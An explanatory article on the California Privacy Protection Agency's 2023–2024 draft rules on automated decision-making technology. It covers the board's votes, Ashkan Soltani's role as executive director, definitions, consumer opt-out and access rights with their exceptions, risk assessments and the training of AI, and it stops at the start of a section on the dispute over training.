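# California's draft rules on automated decision-making technology under Ashkan Soltani, 2023–2024

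## The agency's mandate and how the rules were drafted

Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) is California's regulatory term for software that processes personal information to make decisions about people or to help someone else make them, such as a program that screens résumés. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), a state regulator that now calls itself CalPrivacy, drafted rules on how businesses may use this technology. The drafts would have given consumers the right to know when a business was using ADMT on them, to ask how it worked, and in many cases to refuse. They would also have required businesses to assess the privacy risks of some activities, including training AI. Ashkan Soltani ran the agency throughout this period as its executive director, but he had no vote on the rules.

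### What the law required

The rules are based on the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which gives Californians rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which amended the CCPA and created the agency to write rules under it and enforce it. Both sides in the later dispute could find some support in the proposition's stated goal, which the agency's *Board Handbook* (2024) quotes as "strengthening consumer privacy, while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation".

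The agency's instructions on ADMT are a single sentence, which staff quoted near the front of CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), the first text of the rules, published on 27 November 2023. The agency must write rules that let consumers opt out of a business's use of ADMT, "including profiling", and get access to information about that use. When a consumer asks for access, the business must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved in those decisionmaking processes" and a description of "the likely outcome of the process with respect to the consumer". Profiling means automated processing of personal information to evaluate a person, for example to predict their health, movements or performance at work.

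That sentence does not define ADMT, list the uses that people may opt out of, or specify whether a tool that only advises a human decision-maker counts. Agency staff took this as room to go further than other jurisdictions. Kristen Anderson, one of the agency's attorneys, told the board on 8 December 2023 that staff did not read the delegation as limited to fully automated processing, or to profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects (CPPA, *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting*, 2023). She also pointed out that the CCPA covers the personal information of employees, contractors and job applicants. She said staff had looked at the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Colorado's privacy law, and had tried to harmonize with them where that served the CCPA's own purposes.

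Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce said at the same meeting that the drafts sometimes went beyond the CCPA. Anderson has the stronger argument on the wording alone, since the delegation contains neither of the limits she mentioned. It is harder to say how much authority the voters meant to delegate in so short a sentence, and the board argued about it for the next year.

A separate provision of the CCPA directs the agency to require risk assessments and cybersecurity audits from businesses whose processing of personal information presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security. For the risk assessment, a business must weigh the risks of the processing against its benefits and submit the result to the agency.

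The agency could not simply decline to write any of this. When opponents urged the board in November 2024 to wait for the state legislature to deal with AI, its chair, Jennifer Urban, replied that the law had already given the agency the job. She added, as IAPP (2024) reported, that the agency had been sued on the theory that its regulations were late. (IAPP is the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which runs a news service on privacy law.)

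### The board and its executive director

A five-member board governs the agency. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly each appoint one.

Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, chaired the board when it first discussed the ADMT text. *Board Members Appointed to California Privacy Protection Agency*, the law firm Hunton's notice of the original appointments, described Vinhcent Le as an attorney at the Greenlining Institute who worked on algorithmic bias, and Lydia de la Torre as a law professor at Santa Clara University. The other two members were Jeffrey Worthe and Alastair Mactaggart. Mactaggart, the founder of Californians for Consumer Privacy, became the most persistent opponent of the drafts. IAPP described him as the chief architect of the state's privacy act.

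The executive director runs the agency from day to day, manages its staff, works with the chair on meeting agendas and may speak publicly on the agency's behalf. The board hires the director and can dismiss the director at will. It appointed Soltani in October 2021, by three votes to two. He had previously been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection regulator, and a senior advisor at the White House.

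Proposition 24, as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 24. Establishment of California Privacy Protection Agency*, allows the board to delegate authority to the executive director between meetings, except for rulemaking and resolving enforcement actions. In the memo *Delegation to the Executive Director to Act on Behalf of the Agency*, the agency's general counsel, Philip Laird (2023), proposed a standing delegation to Soltani with the same exclusions. Soltani could therefore oversee the lawyers who worked on a draft and promote it in public, but only the board could advance it.

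Soltani promoted the first draft. In the release that accompanied it, CPPA's *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023), he said that ADMT and AI could "transform key aspects of our lives" and that he was proud California was giving consumers more control over them. Andrews's *CPPA releases initial automated decision-making rules proposal* quotes him telling the news site TechCrunch that the proposals were "by far the most comprehensive and detailed set of rules" in the "AI space". The draft was detailed, at 17 pages, but the board had not yet discussed it, and every page carried a notice that formal rulemaking had not begun. The EU, the obvious comparison, was still negotiating its AI Act.

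At board meetings Soltani dealt more with administration. On 8 December 2023 the board discussed whose costs the agency's economists would count in estimating the burden of the rules. Laird had just given a very preliminary upper bound of 20,000 to 30,000 businesses with annual revenue of $25 million or more, which de la Torre thought low. Soltani explained that the economists were following the method of a 2019 assessment for the state's Department of Justice, which counted businesses with headquarters or a physical presence in California. Mactaggart pointed out that the CCPA also covers companies that do business in the state from elsewhere. The official estimate would therefore leave out part of the cost of compliance. Soltani said the agency was flexible about the model, and he did not use the exchange to argue for broader or narrower rules.

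### Who wrote the first draft

Under California's Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act, a majority of the agency's board may not discuss board business in private, but two members may do so if they act only as an advisory subcommittee. The board gave the early work on its new regulations to such a group, the New Rules Subcommittee, made up of Le and de la Torre.

In its release of 27 November 2023, the agency referred to this subcommittee as the body "that drafted the proposed regulations", and Soltani thanked both staff and the subcommittee. Eleven days later, de la Torre gave the board a different account. She said that the cybersecurity text had started with the subcommittee and had since moved to staff, and that the risk assessment text was still the subcommittee's. The ADMT text, she said, was "actually a staff draft" and "not a subcommittee draft yet", and they had put it forward in that form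 to save time.

Her account is more reliable because she was on the subcommittee and was speaking in front of Le and the staff concerned. The agency's list of documents for the meeting, CPPA's *December 8, 2023 Board Meeting* (2023), also fits her account. It identifies the drafts on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments as the subcommittee's but gives no author for the ADMT text. One item in the CPPA draft, an opt-out from profiling for behavioral advertising, is labeled "subcommittee option", which would be odd if the subcommittee had written the document itself.

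Still, Le and de la Torre contributed to the draft. Neelofer Shaikh, who presented the text with Anderson, told the board that the subcommittee had already given feedback on the conditions for one of the exceptions. So staff wrote the draft with the subcommittee's advice, and the agency overstated the subcommittee's role in its press release.

De la Torre had hoped to produce the next version in subcommittee and rebuild the text around named rights that consumers would understand at once, such as a right to opt out of "intrusive profiling". Shaikh warned that the CCPA does not define "intrusive" and that staff would have to draw the same difficult lines to define it. Le doubted that two members should translate so much feedback from the other three. The board left the revision to staff.

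### From first comments to formal rulemaking

The agency first asked the public for comments on ADMT, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits in September 2021, and asked again in February 2023. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for stronger privacy protection, was among the groups that gave input on the agency's regulations the following month. In July, staff previewed for the board two of the more ambitious ideas in the eventual draft, which concerned profiling children under 16 and using personal information to train ADMT.

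Work on the draft rules up to November 2024 took place before formal rulemaking, the legal procedure a California rule must complete before it becomes binding. Staff first prepare supporting documents, including an economic assessment, and the board approves the package. The agency then publishes a notice and takes public comments, usually for 45 days. Substantive changes after that require another 15 days of comment, and the state's Office of Administrative Law reviews the final text. Board members can consult businesses and advocates privately until the notice is published, but after that, according to the CPPA handbook, they should discuss the rules with interested parties only in public meetings.

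The board took three votes on the way there.

| Date | What the board decided | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | Staff should revise the ADMT draft | de la Torre, Le, Mactaggart, Urban, Worthe | None |
| 8 March 2024 | Staff could prepare the paperwork for formal rulemaking | Le, Urban, Worthe | de la Torre, Mactaggart |
| 8 November 2024 | Formal rulemaking should begin | Le, Liebert, Urban, Worthe | Mactaggart |

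The board was unanimous in December, but two members were uneasy. Laird had recommended putting the rules on ADMT, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits through formal rulemaking as one package, to reduce procedural work and keep the texts consistent. The board voted 5–0 that day to advance the cybersecurity rules, which were further along, but as part of one package they would have to wait for the rest. De la Torre and Mactaggart worried that they would see the next ADMT draft only after staff had finished all the supporting work, when any objection would delay the whole process. Urban therefore worded the motion so that the new draft would come back for "possible" advancement, and de la Torre moved it herself.

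Staff returned with a combined ADMT and risk assessment text, and the disagreement became public at the March meeting. De la Torre proposed another two months of redrafting to win the support of all five members. Urban thought that "extra time is not as valuable as extra information", and the majority sided with her. The 3–2 vote allowed staff to prepare the documents the board would need for a later decision, although people sometimes overstate it as approval of the rules. National Law Review's *CPPA Board Holds Meeting on Revised Draft Regulations for Risk Assessment* (2024) noted that the vote did not start formal rulemaking, which observers then expected in July.

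In May 2024 the agency held public sessions to collect more views. By the board's 10 May meeting, Drew Liebert had joined and de la Torre had left, according to the attendance list in CPPA's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024). De la Torre had been the only member to side with Mactaggart in the March vote.

Soltani told the board on 16 July that the sessions had been "a success" and a productive way to share information about the agency's work. The board did not start formal rulemaking then, but signaled a start in November, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California's Privacy Regulatory Odyssey Continues* (2024), a law firm's account. Unfinished paperwork is the most likely reason for the delay. Laird had warned in December that the economic assessment had to come before any public comment period. By the November meeting the agency had an assessment, which estimated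 the cost to businesses at $3.5 billion.

The board voted on 8 November 2024. The package now also contained rules on how the CCPA applies to insurance companies, as well as updates to existing regulations. Liebert voted with the majority, leaving Mactaggart as the only member opposed. On 22 November the agency published the proposal and opened the comment period, which staff had said would run longer than the usual 45 days.

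At the end of the November meeting, Soltani announced that he would resign in January 2025. Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024) observed that he did not make his reasons clear at the meeting. The agency had grown to 45 employees, and he wrote on its blog that it was "no longer a 'startup' in state government" and had dozens of investigations open. He did not link his departure to the ADMT rules. Staff expected the board to be ready to discuss public comments by February, a month after he was due to leave.

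## Which systems the drafts covered and what rights consumers would have had

Consumers would have had rights only if the tool met the definition of ADMT and the business used it for one of a short list of purposes. For example, a delivery company's address-sorting software might meet the definition but create no duties, because sorting parcels was not on the list. Staff narrowed the definition and rewrote the list between November 2023 and March 2024. The November 2024 proposal kept nearly all of the March wording.

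### What counted as ADMT

In the first draft, CPPA staff defined ADMT as any "system, software, or process" that processed personal information and used computation to make or execute a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking". They set no minimum for how much the tool had to help and listed no exclusions. On a literal reading, a hiring manager who sorted applicants by exam score in a spreadsheet would have been using ADMT.

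Staff raised the threshold in the second text, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024). The technology now had to execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. The last phrase meant using the output "as a key factor in a human's decisionmaking", such as a score that a human reviewer treats as a primary factor. Technology that produced a score would fall outside the definition if a manager glanced at the score but decided on other grounds. But the draft contained no test for telling a key factor from a minor one, which is hard when a reviewer sees a score alongside other material and may not know how much the score weighed.

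The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) explains each provision of the November 2024 proposal, including why it covered advisory tools. The agency argued that when people rely heavily on a tool's output, the tool helps drive the decision, and the privacy harms can follow even if a human approves the decision.

The March draft also excluded everyday tools from the definition of ADMT, provided they did not execute a decision, replace human decision-making or substantially facilitate it. The list covered web hosting, domain registration, networking, caching, website loading, data storage, firewalls, anti-virus and anti-malware programs, spam and robocall filters, spellcheckers, calculators, databases, spreadsheets and "similar technologies". Tools that met this condition were already outside the definition, so the list reassured businesses without giving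 them a real exemption. In an example from staff, a business that used spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to fire was using ADMT.

The core definition is word for word the same in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), the version of 22 November 2024. The spreadsheet example is different. The agency replaced it with two examples about promotion:

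- A business runs regressions on its top managers' personal information to find what they have in common, then looks for junior employees with the same traits and promotes them. This is ADMT, because the spreadsheet is replacing human judgment.
- A manager enters the scores that junior employees received from their managers and colleagues, and the spreadsheet calculates a final score that the manager uses to decide promotions. This is not ADMT, because the spreadsheet merely organizes other people's evaluations.

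The second example is more lenient than the definition above it. A computed score that determines who gets promoted looks like a key factor, and a cautious lawyer reading only the March text would probably have treated it as ADMT. The example excludes it because people supplied the judgments and the software only added them up. The agency explained that businesses had asked when a spreadsheet was a decision-making tool rather than an organizational one.

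All three texts also said that ADMT "includes profiling". Read literally, this would cover an automated evaluation of a person even if no decision followed, so the March draft's higher threshold mattered mainly for decisions and much less for monitoring and advertising. In March, staff also widened the definition of profiling by adding intelligence, ability, aptitude and predispositions, and clarified that health included mental health.

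### The uses that gave consumers rights

| Use of ADMT | November 2023 draft | March 2024 draft and November 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on jobs, credit, housing and similar matters | Covered, as decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects" | Covered, as "significant decisions" |
| Profiling of workers, job applicants and students | Covered | Covered if done by systematic observation; applicants to educational programs added |
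| Profiling in publicly accessible places | Covered | Covered if done by systematic observation |
| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Option for the board to discuss | Covered |
| Profiling of children known to be under 16 | Option for the board to discuss | No separate category |
| Training ADMT on personal information | Option for the board to discuss | Covered if the technology was capable of certain uses |

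The list of important decisions barely changed apart from its name. It covered decisions to give or deny people things like loans and other financial services, housing, insurance, schooling, jobs, contract work, pay, healthcare and essential goods, as well as decisions in criminal justice. In March staff spelled out some of these categories. Employment included hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension, termination, assigning work, and setting pay and bonuses. Education included admission, degrees, suspension and expulsion, and essential goods included groceries, medicine and fuel.

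Staff also added an exception, so that a decision counted only if it used information outside certain CCPA exceptions, which cover some health, credit and financial data that other privacy laws protect. Some lending and healthcare decisions would therefore have been exempt because of the data they used, even though both fields were on the list.

The March draft introduced the term "extensive profiling" for three kinds of profiling that the first draft had listed separately: profiling at work or in education, in publicly accessible places, and for behavioral advertising. For the first two, staff now required systematic observation, defined as "methodical and regular or continuous observation". The first draft had covered any automated evaluation of an employee, but under the March draft a single automated personality test would no longer count as extensive profiling. A business that used the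 test to choose whom to hire could still be making a significant decision with it.

The condition probably exempted fewer products than it might seem to. The first draft's examples of workplace profiling included keystroke loggers, attention monitors, location trackers and tools that watch web browsing, most of which run continuously. For public places, the March draft gave the example of a grocery chain that tracks shoppers' phones over Wi-Fi to study how they move through its stores. A chain that did this regularly would have been covered by either draft.

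Behavioral advertising did not have to involve systematic observation to be covered. The March draft was the broader one on this point, because staff turned an option into a rule and defined behavioral advertising broadly. The CCPA defines only "cross-context" behavioral advertising, which uses a person's activity across different businesses. Staff also included advertising based on activity within a company's own sites and services, so a retailer that chose ads for its own website from a customer's past purchases there would have had to offer an opt-out. The rule did not cover advertising based only on the customer's current interaction, provided the retailer did not build a profile from it or pass the information to a third party.

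The first draft would have required businesses to get opt-in consent before profiling children for behavioral advertising, from a parent if the child was under 13 and from the child at ages 13 to 15. The March text dropped both this rule and a wider option on profiling children. In November 2024 the agency instead proposed classifying the personal information of children known to be under 16 as sensitive, which would let them limit its use under a different CCPA right.

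### The notice before use

A business had to give the consumer a pre-use notice before processing their information with the technology, and through the channel it normally used to deal with them. Under the March draft the notice had to be prominent and had to contain:

- the specific purpose of the technology, in terms more precise than "to improve our services"
- the right to opt out and how to use it, or the exception that allowed the business to refuse
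- the right to access information and how to request it
- a statement that the business could not retaliate against people who used their rights
- a plain-language account of the technology's logic, the key parameters affecting its output, what the output would be, how the business planned to use it and what part humans would play.

A business could provide the last item through a link. It did not have to reveal anything that would compromise its security, fraud prevention or safety measures, and notices about training alone could be shorter. A business could also combine notices. For example, an employer that regularly used one program to assign work could give a single notice instead of one for each assignment.

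The agency thought the other rights depended on the notice, since people cannot refuse a technology they do not know about. It included the line on retaliation because people, especially workers, might otherwise be afraid to object.

Staff also removed two requirements from the first version of the notice. The November 2023 draft would have required a business to explain why its key parameters were key, and to disclose whether anyone had evaluated the technology for "validity, reliability, and fairness" and with what result. Removing the evaluation disclosure became more important once staff rewrote the exceptions.

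### How opting out would have worked

A business had to offer at least two ways to opt out, one of them matching the way it usually dealt with the consumer. A business that dealt with consumers online had to provide an opt-out form through a link in the pre-use notice. A cookie banner was not enough by itself, because cookies concern the collection of data and not necessarily its use in ADMT. The business could not require consumers to open an account to opt out. It could let them choose which uses to refuse, as long as it also offered a single option to refuse them all.

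If someone opted out before the processing started, the business could not start it. If they opted out later, the business had to stop as soon as feasible and within 15 business days. It also had to tell its service providers and anyone else processing the data for this purpose to do the same. It could no longer use or keep personal information the technology had already processed, and it had to wait at least 12 months before asking the person to agree again. All three texts contained the same rules.

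The remaining changes were small. The first draft let a business verify the identity of a person opting out in some cases, if it had documented that a fraudulent opt-out would probably harm consumers. In March staff removed this option, but a business could still reject a request if it had good, documented reason to think the request was fraudulent. The November 2024 proposal set the opt-out link's title as "Opt-out of Automated Decisionmaking Technology" and put the ban on retaliation in the opt-out and access sections themselves.

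### When a business could refuse

Every version let a business refuse an opt-out if it needed the technology for security, to resist fraud and other illegal acts, or to protect people's physical safety, and used it only for those purposes. The first draft and the later texts otherwise differed considerably.

The first draft had one further exception, for technology necessary to provide a good or service that the consumer had specifically requested. To rely on it, the business had to have "no reasonable alternative method of processing". The agency would presume that an alternative existed if anyone in the same or a similar industry was using one, or ever had. The business could rebut the presumption in three ways:

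- The alternative would be futile. Staff gave the example of a service that must screen thousands of résumés within hours to fill a same-day job.
- The alternative would be less valid, reliable and fair, for instance because it was more likely to disadvantage a protected group.
- Developing the alternative would cause extreme hardship. The example was a company with $25 million in revenue and 20 employees that would have to hire 50 specialists.

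The business would also have had to document its case and give the documentation to the agency within five business days of a request. The test would have been hard to meet. People made decisions about loans, tenancies and jobs long before software did, so the presumption would have applied to almost any established industry. The test also suited workplace monitoring poorly, since employees do not usually request monitoring as a service.

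In March staff dropped the test and wrote four exceptions tied to particular uses. The human appeal exception was the broadest and applied to any significant decision. A business could refuse the opt-out if it let the consumer appeal to a qualified person who had authority to overturn the decision and had to consider the information the consumer provided. An appeal is weaker than an opt-out in one respect, because the consumer has to go through the automated decision first. The March draft set no deadline for answering an appeal. Under the November 2024 proposal the business would have had 45 days, or up to 90 if it gave a reason.

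The other three exceptions covered educational admissions and hiring, the allocation of work and pay, and the profiling of workers and students. The technology had to be necessary for that purpose and used for nothing else. The business had to have evaluated it to ensure that it worked as intended and did not discriminate against protected classes, and had to have adopted policies, procedures and training to ensure the same. A business that bought its software could review the vendor's evaluation instead of doing its own.

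An employer that met these conditions could have refused the opt-out without offering an appeal. It would not have needed an outside auditor to do the evaluation. Staff had also cut evaluation results from the notice, so workers would have learned which exception their employer was relying on but not what the evaluation found.

The profiling exception covered only performance at work or in an educational program, and staff defined performance at work to exclude union membership, interest in unionizing, interest in other jobs and an employee's location when off duty. An employer that used monitoring software to identify union organizers could not have relied on the exception. Promotion, demotion and firing had no exception, so an employer that wanted to refuse an opt-out from those decisions would normally have needed to offer an appeal. A business that used facial recognition, emotion detection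 or similar technology for a significant decision or extensive profiling would have had to evaluate the technology regardless.

None of the exceptions applied to behavioral advertising in any of the texts, and the later two also ruled them out for training. The California Privacy Protection Agency reasoned that the exceptions were for situations where an opt-out might be infeasible, such as same-day hiring, and that advertising was not one of them. The agency's explanation describes the security exception as available only for profiling, but the proposed text also extends it to significant decisions, and a business would presumably have followed the text.

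### Asking how the technology was used

The access right let consumers ask what a system had done in their own case. Under the March draft the business had to verify who was asking and reply within 45 days. In plain language, it had to explain:

- the specific purpose for which it had used the technology on that person
- the output, such as a score or a category
- how it had used the output, including its role in any significant decision and the role of any human
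- how the system's logic, with its assumptions and limitations, had applied to the person, and which key parameters had affected the result.

Uses solely for training were exempt. The agency considered the output itself essential because someone who found a mistake in it could then use the CCPA's right to correct inaccurate information.

The first draft would have required businesses to disclose more, including any other factors in the decision and the results of any evaluation. They would also have had to give consumers a way to see the range of possible outputs, which became optional in March, and tell them how to complain to the agency and the attorney general. But its access section set no deadline for a response. In November 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed that businesses confirm receipt within 10 business days and be able to extend March's 45-day deadline to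 90 days if they explained the delay.

After certain adverse decisions, the business would also have had to tell the person within 15 business days that it had used ADMT and that they could ask for an explanation. The agency reasoned that an employee fired two years after receiving a pre-use notice might not remember it.

The March list of adverse decisions included the loss of a job, a pay cut, expulsion, and the denial of a loan, housing, insurance or healthcare. It left out rejection for a job, though the first draft had given the denial of an employment opportunity as an example. The omission would have hurt job applicants, who are among the people most likely to encounter an automated screening tool. They could still have asked for access, but businesses that rejected them would not have had to remind them that they could.

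### A rideshare driver under the March 2024 draft

The staff's March draft included the example of a rideshare company that uses ADMT to allocate rides and set its drivers' fares and bonuses. Both uses involved significant decisions because the California Privacy Protection Agency counted the assignment of work and per-assignment pay as employment or contracting matters. This would have applied whether the drivers were employees or independent contractors.

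Before the first ride, the company would have to give the driver a pre-use notice, most naturally in its app. One notice could cover both rides and pay, and the company would not have to repeat it for each trip. The notice would have to state the system's purpose in specific terms and list the key parameters, which might be the driver's location, the time of day and local demand. It would also have to say what the system produces (a ride offer and a fare) and whether a person reviews the result.

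If a driver asked to opt out, the ride-hailing company would probably refuse, citing the exception for allocating work and pay. It would argue that it could not match riders and drivers by hand within seconds. To rely on the exception, it would need to have evaluated the system for accuracy and discrimination, put safeguards in place, and named the exception in the notice. Without the evaluation, it would have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal.

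The word "solely" could also cause trouble for the company if the same system decided which drivers to remove from the platform, because the company would then be using it for more than rides and pay. Removal, if it counted as termination, would need a different exception, most likely the human appeal. If the company also profiled drivers for behavioral advertising, it would have to let them opt out of that profiling.

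If the driver asked for an explanation, the company would have 45 days to answer. Because it had used the technology on the driver more than four times in 12 months, a threshold most drivers would pass on their first day, it could send a summary. This would cover the system's outputs over the past year, the parameters that had affected them on average, and how those parameters had generally applied to the driver. It might not explain why a particular trip had paid so little.

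If the system cut a driver's pay, the company would have to send the driver a notice within 15 business days, stating that it had used ADMT for the decision and that the driver could request access. A lower rate per mile would clearly qualify. A single low fare is a less clear case, because the draft required a notice when a worker's compensation "decreased" without specifying a baseline. If every low fare counted, the company might have to send some drivers several notices a day.

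The business would not have to explain the cut in the notice. A driver who learned of the cut only from a notice sent on the last permitted day, and who asked for an explanation at once, could wait about nine weeks from the decision for an answer. Under the November 2024 proposal, which allowed a longer extension, the wait could reach almost 16 weeks.

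## Risk assessments and the training of AI

The rideshare company would also have had to write a risk assessment before it assigned its first ride. This requirement would have applied even if nobody objected, whereas opt-outs and access requests help only the people who make them. The assessment rules also covered activities that involve no ADMT, and they covered the training of AI more broadly than the consumer rights did.

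### What triggered an assessment

In its March 2024 draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency listed four activities that presented a significant risk to consumers' privacy:

- selling or sharing personal information
- processing sensitive personal information, such as precise location or ethnicity
- using ADMT for a significant decision or for extensive profiling
- processing personal information to train ADMT or AI capable of certain uses.

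The first two activities that would have required a risk assessment need not involve automation. In one of the draft's examples, a toy seller collects children's names, addresses and birthdays on paper forms in its stores so that it can mail them coupons. The seller would have needed an assessment because the agency's staff treated this information as sensitive. Employers could have processed their workers' sensitive information for payroll, benefits and similar administration without an assessment.

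A business could write one risk assessment for a set of similar activities. It could also reuse an assessment it had done under another law, if it added anything else California required.

### What a business had to write down

The business had to document:

- its purpose, in terms more specific than "security purposes"
- the kinds of personal information involved, and the minimum it needed for that purpose
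- how it would collect, use and keep the information, roughly how many people it concerned, who else would receive it and what consumers had been told
- the technology, including the logic and output of any ADMT it used for significant decisions or extensive profiling
- the benefits to itself, consumers and the public, with an estimate of any expected profit where possible
- the harms to privacy and their causes
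- the safeguards it planned, and how far they would reduce those harms.

Staff suggested considering harms such as data breaches, discrimination, lower pay, higher prices and stigma. They also listed psychological harm, such as the stress of seeing alcohol advertisements after visiting websites about substance abuse.

The draft rules required a business using ADMT for a significant decision or extensive profiling to state whether it had evaluated the technology to ensure that it worked as intended and did not discriminate. The business also had to list its policies, procedures and training for the same purpose. For most uses, it could have answered that it had done no evaluation and still completed this part of the risk assessment, though facial recognition and similar technologies were subject to a separate duty to evaluate. The answer was still supposed to affect the assessment's result.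 In its statement of reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency argued that facial recognition without accuracy safeguards posed a higher risk, which could make the processing unlawful.

A business could do the risk assessment itself, but staff whose jobs involved the processing had to contribute. It could also consult outside experts or consumer groups. The assessment had to name the people who approved it, including whoever decided whether the processing would go ahead. The agency required these names partly because commenters had warned that risk assessments can become paperwork exercises.

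### The ban and the timetable

A business could not process personal information if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits. This ban gave the assessment legal force. The agency based the ban on the CCPA, whose stated goal for risk assessments is to restrict or prohibit such processing.

The ban left businesses a lot of discretion. They could count benefits to themselves, and the draft had no scale for comparing, say, $2 million in profit with the distress of 10,000 people. They weighed the two themselves and did not need the agency's approval to start. Enforcement would therefore have depended on the agency or the attorney general asking for the full assessment, which either could do at any time. The business would then have had 10 business days to produce it.

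The draft rules required a business to finish the assessment before it began processing, review it at least every three years, and update it immediately after a material change. The business had to keep each assessment for at least five years or as long as the processing continued, whichever was longer. It would have had 24 months to assess processing already under way when the rules took effect. A developer that had finished training a model by then would apparently not have had to assess that training.

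The first filing with the California Privacy Protection Agency was also due within 24 months, and later ones every year. Businesses would have filed only abridged assessments. Under the March 2024 draft, these listed the activity that triggered the assessment, its purpose and the categories of personal information. In November 2024 the agency added an explanation of the safeguards but still left out the harms and benefits, so its staff could not have used an annual filing to check how a business had weighed them. The agency was trying to protect confidential business information, since the public could request the filings under the state's public records law.

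The agency also changed what a senior executive had to certify. Under the March draft, the executive would have certified that the business had complied with the risk assessment rules, including the ban. Under the November proposal, the executive would have certified that the business had conducted its assessments as the rules required. The November version is probably easier to sign because it does not clearly cover the result of the weighing.

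### How training entered the drafts

The CPPA published the first draft in November 2023 but dated it December 2023. The draft dealt with training in one line, as an option for the board to discuss. This option would have let consumers opt out of the use of their personal information to train any ADMT, regardless of its capabilities. Businesses could still have relied on the exceptions for security and fraud prevention, and consumers would have had a right of access.

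In March staff limited the opt-out to ADMT capable of four uses and removed every exception to it. They also dropped the access right and wrote a longer list of uses for risk assessments, which covered AI as well as ADMT.

| What the technology is capable of being used for | Notice and opt-out: training ADMT | Risk assessment: training ADMT or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions | Yes | Yes |
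| Establishing a person's identity | Yes | Yes |
| Physical or biological identification or profiling | Yes | Yes |
| Generating deepfakes | Yes | Yes |
| Operating generative models, such as large language models | No | Yes |

The California Privacy Protection Agency's March draft defined AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect the physical or digital world. Unlike ADMT, AI did not have to play a part in a decision, so a program that writes poems would be AI but not normally ADMT. The draft defined training as the process by which the technology finds patterns, learns actions or is taught to produce a desired output. This included adjusting an algorithm's parameters, so the definition probably covered fine-tuning an existing model as well as building a new one.

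The draft rules defined physical or biological identification or profiling as identifying or evaluating people from their bodies, for example by their faces, voices or gestures. They defined a deepfake as fake or altered audio, images or video of a person, presented as truthful without that person's knowledge and permission.

The November 2024 proposal kept both lists, changing only the sentence that introduced the opt-out list. In March, training uses "included" the four items, but in November they were limited to those four. This removed any suggestion that the agency could add other kinds of training without amending the rule.

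### A company training facial recognition

In one of the draft's examples, a technology provider called Business F wants to extract faceprints from consumers' photographs to train facial recognition. Business F would have needed a risk assessment because facial recognition can establish identity.

Business F would have had to explain why it needed faceprints, how many people's photographs it would use and what it was doing about the quality of the data. Quality included representativeness, which matters because, as the agency noted, facial recognition appears more likely to mismatch women and people of color. The duties to describe a system's logic and report any evaluation for discrimination applied only to the use of ADMT, so Business F could have completed its training assessment without doing either, although it might have had to list discrimination among the harms.

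The company would very probably have had to give notice and offer an opt-out too, because staff put establishing identity on the ADMT list and elsewhere described facial recognition as a form of ADMT. Before training began, the company would have had to tell the people in the photographs which listed uses the technology was capable of and what kinds of their information it would process. It would not have had to explain how the system worked.

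Under the draft rules, a business training an automated decision-making system on personal information would have had to honor every request to opt out of the training, even if it was building the system for security. A store that used facial recognition to catch shoplifters could therefore have refused a shopper's request to opt out of the scanning, but not a request to keep their face out of the training data.

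The ordinary opt-out rules also applied to people who objected after training had started. But the draft did not specify whether a company had to retrain or delete a model already trained on their information.

### A company training a language model

A company that trained a general-purpose language model on its customers' messages would clearly have needed a risk assessment, since the draft rules named generative models in the list of what required one. It is much less clear whether the company would also have had to give customers notice and an opt-out.

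The opt-out list did not include generative models, but a generative model might be capable of a use that was on the list, even if the company had built it only to answer questions about parcel deliveries. An employer could ask it to rank job applicants, and a lender could ask it to summarize applications and recommend whom to reject. If the model could also produce realistic speech or images, someone could use it to make deepfakes.

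By "capable of being used", staff probably meant something narrow, such as the uses a developer designs or sells the model for. If the phrase covered any model that someone could use in this way, the opt-out would reach almost any general-purpose model, and leaving generative models off the list would have had little effect.

But the wording favors the broad reading. Staff wrote "proposed use" when they meant what a business planned to do, and "permitted use" in the rules for developers, but they used neither phrase here. On the broad reading, a developer could not avoid the opt-out by banning customers from using its model in hiring, because the model would still be capable of that use.

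The developer would still have had one good argument, that its model was not ADMT, because a model in training has usually not profiled anyone or played a part in a decision about them. But accepting this argument would have meant that the opt-out rarely applied to training, so the agency would probably have looked at what the finished system could do. For that reason, a cautious developer would have offered the opt-out.

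Developers had to list the relevant capabilities in the notice before they processed anyone's information, but with a large language model, they may not know all of them until they have trained and tested it.

### What developers had to tell their customers

Many businesses buy their systems from someone else and know little about how they work. The draft therefore put two duties on developers whose technology was trained on personal information.

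A developer that supplied ADMT or AI to another business for an activity requiring a risk assessment had to give that business "all facts necessary" to conduct its own assessment. An employer buying a résumé screener, for instance, would need to know the system's logic and what its scores meant. The section had no exception for trade secrets.

A developer whose training of the technology required a risk assessment also had to give anyone it allowed to use the technology, whether a business or an individual, a plain-language explanation of the relevant requirements and limitations. But the developer had to explain only the limitations it had identified, so one that did little testing might have had few to report.

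Neither duty applied to a system trained without personal information. An employer that bought a résumé screener trained entirely on invented applicants would still have had to assess its own use of the screener, but would have had no right under this section to the facts it needed. The agency explained that its rules were about the processing of personal information. That limit is consistent with its mandate, but it would not help the applicants whom the screener rejects.

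### The dispute over training

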